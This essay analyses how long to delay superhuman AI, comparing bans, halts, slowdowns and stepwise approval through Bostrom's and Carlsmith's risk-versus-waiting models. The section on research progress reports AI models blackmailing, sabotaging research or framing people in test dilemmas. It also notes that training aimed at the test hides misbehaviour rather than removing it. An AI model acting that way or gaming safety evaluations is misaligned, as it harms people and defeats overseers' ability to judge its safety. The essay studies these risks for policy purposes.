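Companies, laws, treaties and threats might each delay superhuman AI, probably for years rather than decades. Whether a few years would be enough depends on what researchers achieve in that time and how much danger people will accept at the end of it. Waiting also does harm, because people whom advanced AI might have saved will die in the meantime.

### Four kinds of restraint

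People who want AI developers to hold back may want a permanent ban, a halt until some condition holds, a slowdown, or approval at each step. Under that last option, a developer may build the next system once it has shown that the system will be safe enough. This resembles what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "if-then commitments", in which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability delays until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic made such a commitment in 2023.

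| Kind of restraint | Premises that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Superhuman agents will never be safe enough, or would be objectionable even if they obeyed, and governments can enforce the ban indefinitely |
| Halt until a condition holds | The next systems are probably too dangerous, and researchers can make progress without building them |
| Slowdown | Safety research can't keep up at the present pace but could at a lower one |
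| Approval at each step | Evaluators can tell whether the next system is safe enough before anyone builds it |

These premises show what would change each supporter's mind. A breakthrough in alignment might satisfy MIRI but not opponents of corporate power. MIRI wants the halt in its treaty mainly because it expects present methods to fail. Amodei wants a slowdown because he thinks research can keep up if it has more time.

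People who rely on restraint need not halt today, but they must accept a halt if a slower pace is still too fast or if nobody can show that the next system is safe. If research then stalls, requiring approval at each step becomes an indefinite halt in practice. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, therefore wants people to have the means to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that anyone who admits humanity might survive only by slowing down, yet opposes slowing down, is in effect planning to die in that case. This is a good argument for having brakes, but it doesn't settle when to use them or for how long.

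### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom tried to calculate how long to wait, counting only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose people had to build superintelligence now or never, and building it had a chance x of killing everyone at once. Building it would lengthen the average life if

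(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97 per cent would be worth taking. This result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the model, everyone has the same chance of dying in any year, 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 afterwards. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the research saves more people than die in the meantime. These two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

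P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and λ is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, λ is about 0.105 and P is about 19 per cent. The table gives the best wait for several starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
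| By 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when the risk is high and research is fairly slow. If research is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

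Bostrom then lets the rate of research vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when they can study it directly and use it to help. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 per cent for the next year and much more slowly after that. An initial risk of 20 per cent would drop to about 10.5 per cent in 16 months, when he would launch. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying to build the system and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

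This pause comes after the decision to build, so it protects people only if researchers can study the system without losing control of it and nobody steals or misuses it. METR's warning about unreleased models and the OpenAI agents' break-ins in July 2026 are reasons to doubt that. If the system becomes dangerous during training, a pause before full use comes too late.

Bostrom's model also shows why a fixed waiting period is a crude rule. When he adds imperfect safety tests, the best policy is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. This supports approval at each step, provided the people in charge act on the results.

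In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is only partly fair, because with a 50 per cent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best choice in the model is to wait more than nine years. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

A stronger objection is that the calculation ignores everyone not yet born. One reader pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this perspective all things considered and was examining one part of a more complex moral view.

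### Counting future generations

Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to civilisation. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so an individual's background risk is about 0.75 per cent a year. He puts civilisation's background risk, from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century. For simplicity, he assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove both risks. To a first approximation, waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that year's background risk.

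Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent, and each year of waiting lowers it by less than the year before.

| Year of waiting | Reduction in percentage points | Risk remaining | Worth it for people now alive (0.75)? | Worth it for civilisation (0.1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 9.5% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 9.45% | No | No |

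People who considered only themselves would stop waiting after three years, and those who considered only civilisation's survival would stop after four. The approximation slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because some people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway, but correcting for this doesn't change either figure here.

Either way, people would build a system with about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the rule, they stop waiting once further delay would do more harm than good, which may be long before the danger is low. Carlsmith accepts this to some extent. He warns against very high absolute standards, such as formal proof or near-complete agreement that development is safe, because other dangers continue in the meantime. The public statement of October 2025 calls for "broad scientific consensus", which is the kind of standard he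 questions.

But comparing one year at a time can end the wait too soon. Suppose a new method would cut the risk by four points in the sixth year. Waiting through years four to six would then lower it by 4.55 points in all. The background risk over those three years would be 2.25 points for an individual and 0.3 for civilisation, so waiting would be better by both standards. A stall in research may therefore be a reason to try a different approach before launching, at least if one has a fair chance of working.

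Bostrom and Carlsmith also disagree about the death rate of people now alive. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent a year by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left. Carlsmith thinks this rate is much too high. His lower figure is better for a short wait, because most people die in old age, but too low for a long one, because the people now alive would age. The table puts each figure into the earlier formula to show how much the result depends on it, assuming a starting risk of 20 per cent that shrinks by a tenth each year.

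| Background risk per year | Build when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (people now alive, Bostrom) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.75% (people now alive, Carlsmith) | 6% | About 11 years |
| 0.1% (civilisation, Carlsmith) | 0.9% | About 29 years |

The two standards differed by one year when research quickly ran out of easy gains, and by 18 years when it continued steadily. So the pattern of future research matters as much as whose interests count. A few years of restraint would capture most of the gains if they come early, but would end far too soon if they come steadily.

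*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. The formula gives a similar result if research is slow. If research reduces the risk by only 2 per cent of its level each year, civilisation should build at a risk of about 5 per cent. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. That is a reason not to let a few executives choose the date, since they would bear only a small part of the harm from a mistake.

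### Stopping and approving

Carlsmith distinguishes stopping development, which he calls "red-lighting", from approving more of it, or "green-lighting". An inspector enforcing a stop has to detect forbidden jobs in data centres, but an official considering approval has to judge whether a more capable system would do what people want. The official therefore still faces the alignment problem, as an evaluator, and a halt only gives them more time to work on it.

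Within one country, approval could work much as it does for aircraft. A company would send a regulator evidence that its next system was safe enough, and the regulator's staff would keep the company's secrets. Several companies could keep competing, and the regulator would not need to build or own any AI.

Approval is much harder between rivals such as the United States and China. To show an international body that a system was safe, American developers might have to reveal how they trained it, and some of the body's staff might be working for China. Leaked methods would also help secret projects, shortening the time a pause could safely last. The two governments could share all their methods, but the country with better algorithms would lose its advantage. The governments could instead ban all further development, but Carlsmith thinks they are less likely to adopt a plan with no route to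 approval. AI systems might one day check the evidence and reveal only the verdict, but both governments would have to trust those systems first.

Researchers also have to improve alignment without improving the systems that the restraint forbids, and the two kinds of work overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which is one reason Casper thought progress in alignment brings powerful AI sooner. Carlsmith hopes AI will do much of the alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow. But that would take capable models and a lot of computing power, and a strict halt would limit both.

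He therefore doubts that a single pause followed by a return to racing is the right plan. He would apply restraint at each new level of ability and adjust the standard as conditions changed. For example, if an unapproved project were catching up, officials might have to accept more risk from an approved one.

### Never building

Carlsmith thinks a permanent ban on building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, even though it seems to remove the need for alignment, because people would lose the benefits for ever. He also thinks the ban would be too easy to evade to last. Safer systems might provide some of those benefits. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes "tool AI", which would not combine generality, autonomy and high capability, but Carlsmith expects people to give up more under that plan than its supporters hope.

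His doubts about permanence are well founded. Even if five builders each had a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all five would do so for a century would be only about 61 per cent. People who want a permanent ban therefore have reason to support alignment research too, in case the ban fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to delay superintelligence for a very long time, but not forever. They would use the time to make some people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade with biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Detailed computer copies of human brains could work faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology. Under either plan, the new researchers would still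 have to solve alignment, and enhanced people might seek power for themselves.

### How quickly research lowers the risk

These calculations are useful only with some idea of how quickly waiting makes AI safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from Anthropic. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They chose models trained before Anthropic had published these tests, so that the models could not already know about them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave copies of it different kinds of further training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

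| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples that explain the reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

In the last kind of training, the model only gave advice, but the training carried over to tests in which it had to act. The model trained this way also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call that approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

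The experiments show that a score can fall much faster than the problem behind it, so a wait of a year or two might reduce the danger from a superhuman agent much less than it reduces these scores. A company that needed a good score for approval to continue could also train its model for the test. Officials would therefore need tests that the company had not seen, preferably of situations unlike those in the model's training.

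Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released Anthropic model. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests cut its blackmail rate to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Some training methods carry over well to new situations, but others mainly improve test scores, so it looks optimistic to assume that risk will fall smoothly each year.

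Carlsmith thinks research could easily lower the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year, at least for some years. His estimate is plausible if the risk starts high, but it is a judgement, and no experiment on today's models can measure the danger from a superhuman agent.

At least some of this research could continue during a halt. Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training even a trillion-weight model on 85 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, a twentieth of what MIRI's draft treaty allows without permission. The treaty's ban on research into better training methods could be a bigger obstacle, because somebody would have to decide whether a new way of teaching a model good behaviour fell under the ban.

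### What the time was worth in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, but the leading developers did not pause.

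Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in sophisticated ways, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable, because he sees today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

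He is probably right about alignment research. *Teaching Claude Why* deals with failures that appeared when models began to use tools, and researchers could hardly have studied those failures in 2023. But the letter's signatories also wanted time for institutions to prepare. Three years later, governments still lacked reliable ways to monitor chips remotely, and companies had only begun to let in embedded evaluators. People could have started on both in 2023, even without a pause.

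Amodei's reasoning also has no obvious stopping point. If each new model teaches researchers more than the last, there will always be a reason to build one more. That reason weakens once a system is too dangerous to study safely, and developers would have to recognise the danger before building it.

### What delay costs

The most obvious harm from delay is lost lives. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Only the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented count towards this harm, and there would be fewer of them if a halt still allowed specialised medical AI. Delay can also let a rival catch up, and enforcing it can concentrate power.

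The world may become more dangerous during the wait, for example if existing AI systems help more people make biological weapons. If civilisation's background risk rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the wait in the worked example would end after three years instead of four under the civilisation standard. Better medicine or stronger pandemic defences would instead make a longer wait more worthwhile.

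Bostrom worries that if people paused too early and saw no benefit, they would be less willing to pause when it mattered. He also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, since most of them would be neither very old nor very ill.

Ending a halt carries another danger. If developers cannot train large models but can keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they accumulate unused capability, often called an overhang. In Anthropic's example, chips and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in a normal year, or ninefold together. At that rate, developers could apply a 729-fold improvement to their next model after a three-year halt. Researchers would have had no chance to study intermediate models, and society would have had no time to adapt to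 them.

A stricter halt would reduce the overhang. If governments froze the number of chips and cut algorithmic progress by 90 per cent, the improvement over three years would be only about 1.4-fold. Governments could also lift a looser halt in stages, permitting a ninefold increase at a time and testing each new model before allowing the next. But they could do this only if they were still in control when the halt ended. If a country ended the halt by breaking the agreement, its rivals would have a strong incentive to use at once everything they had accumulated.
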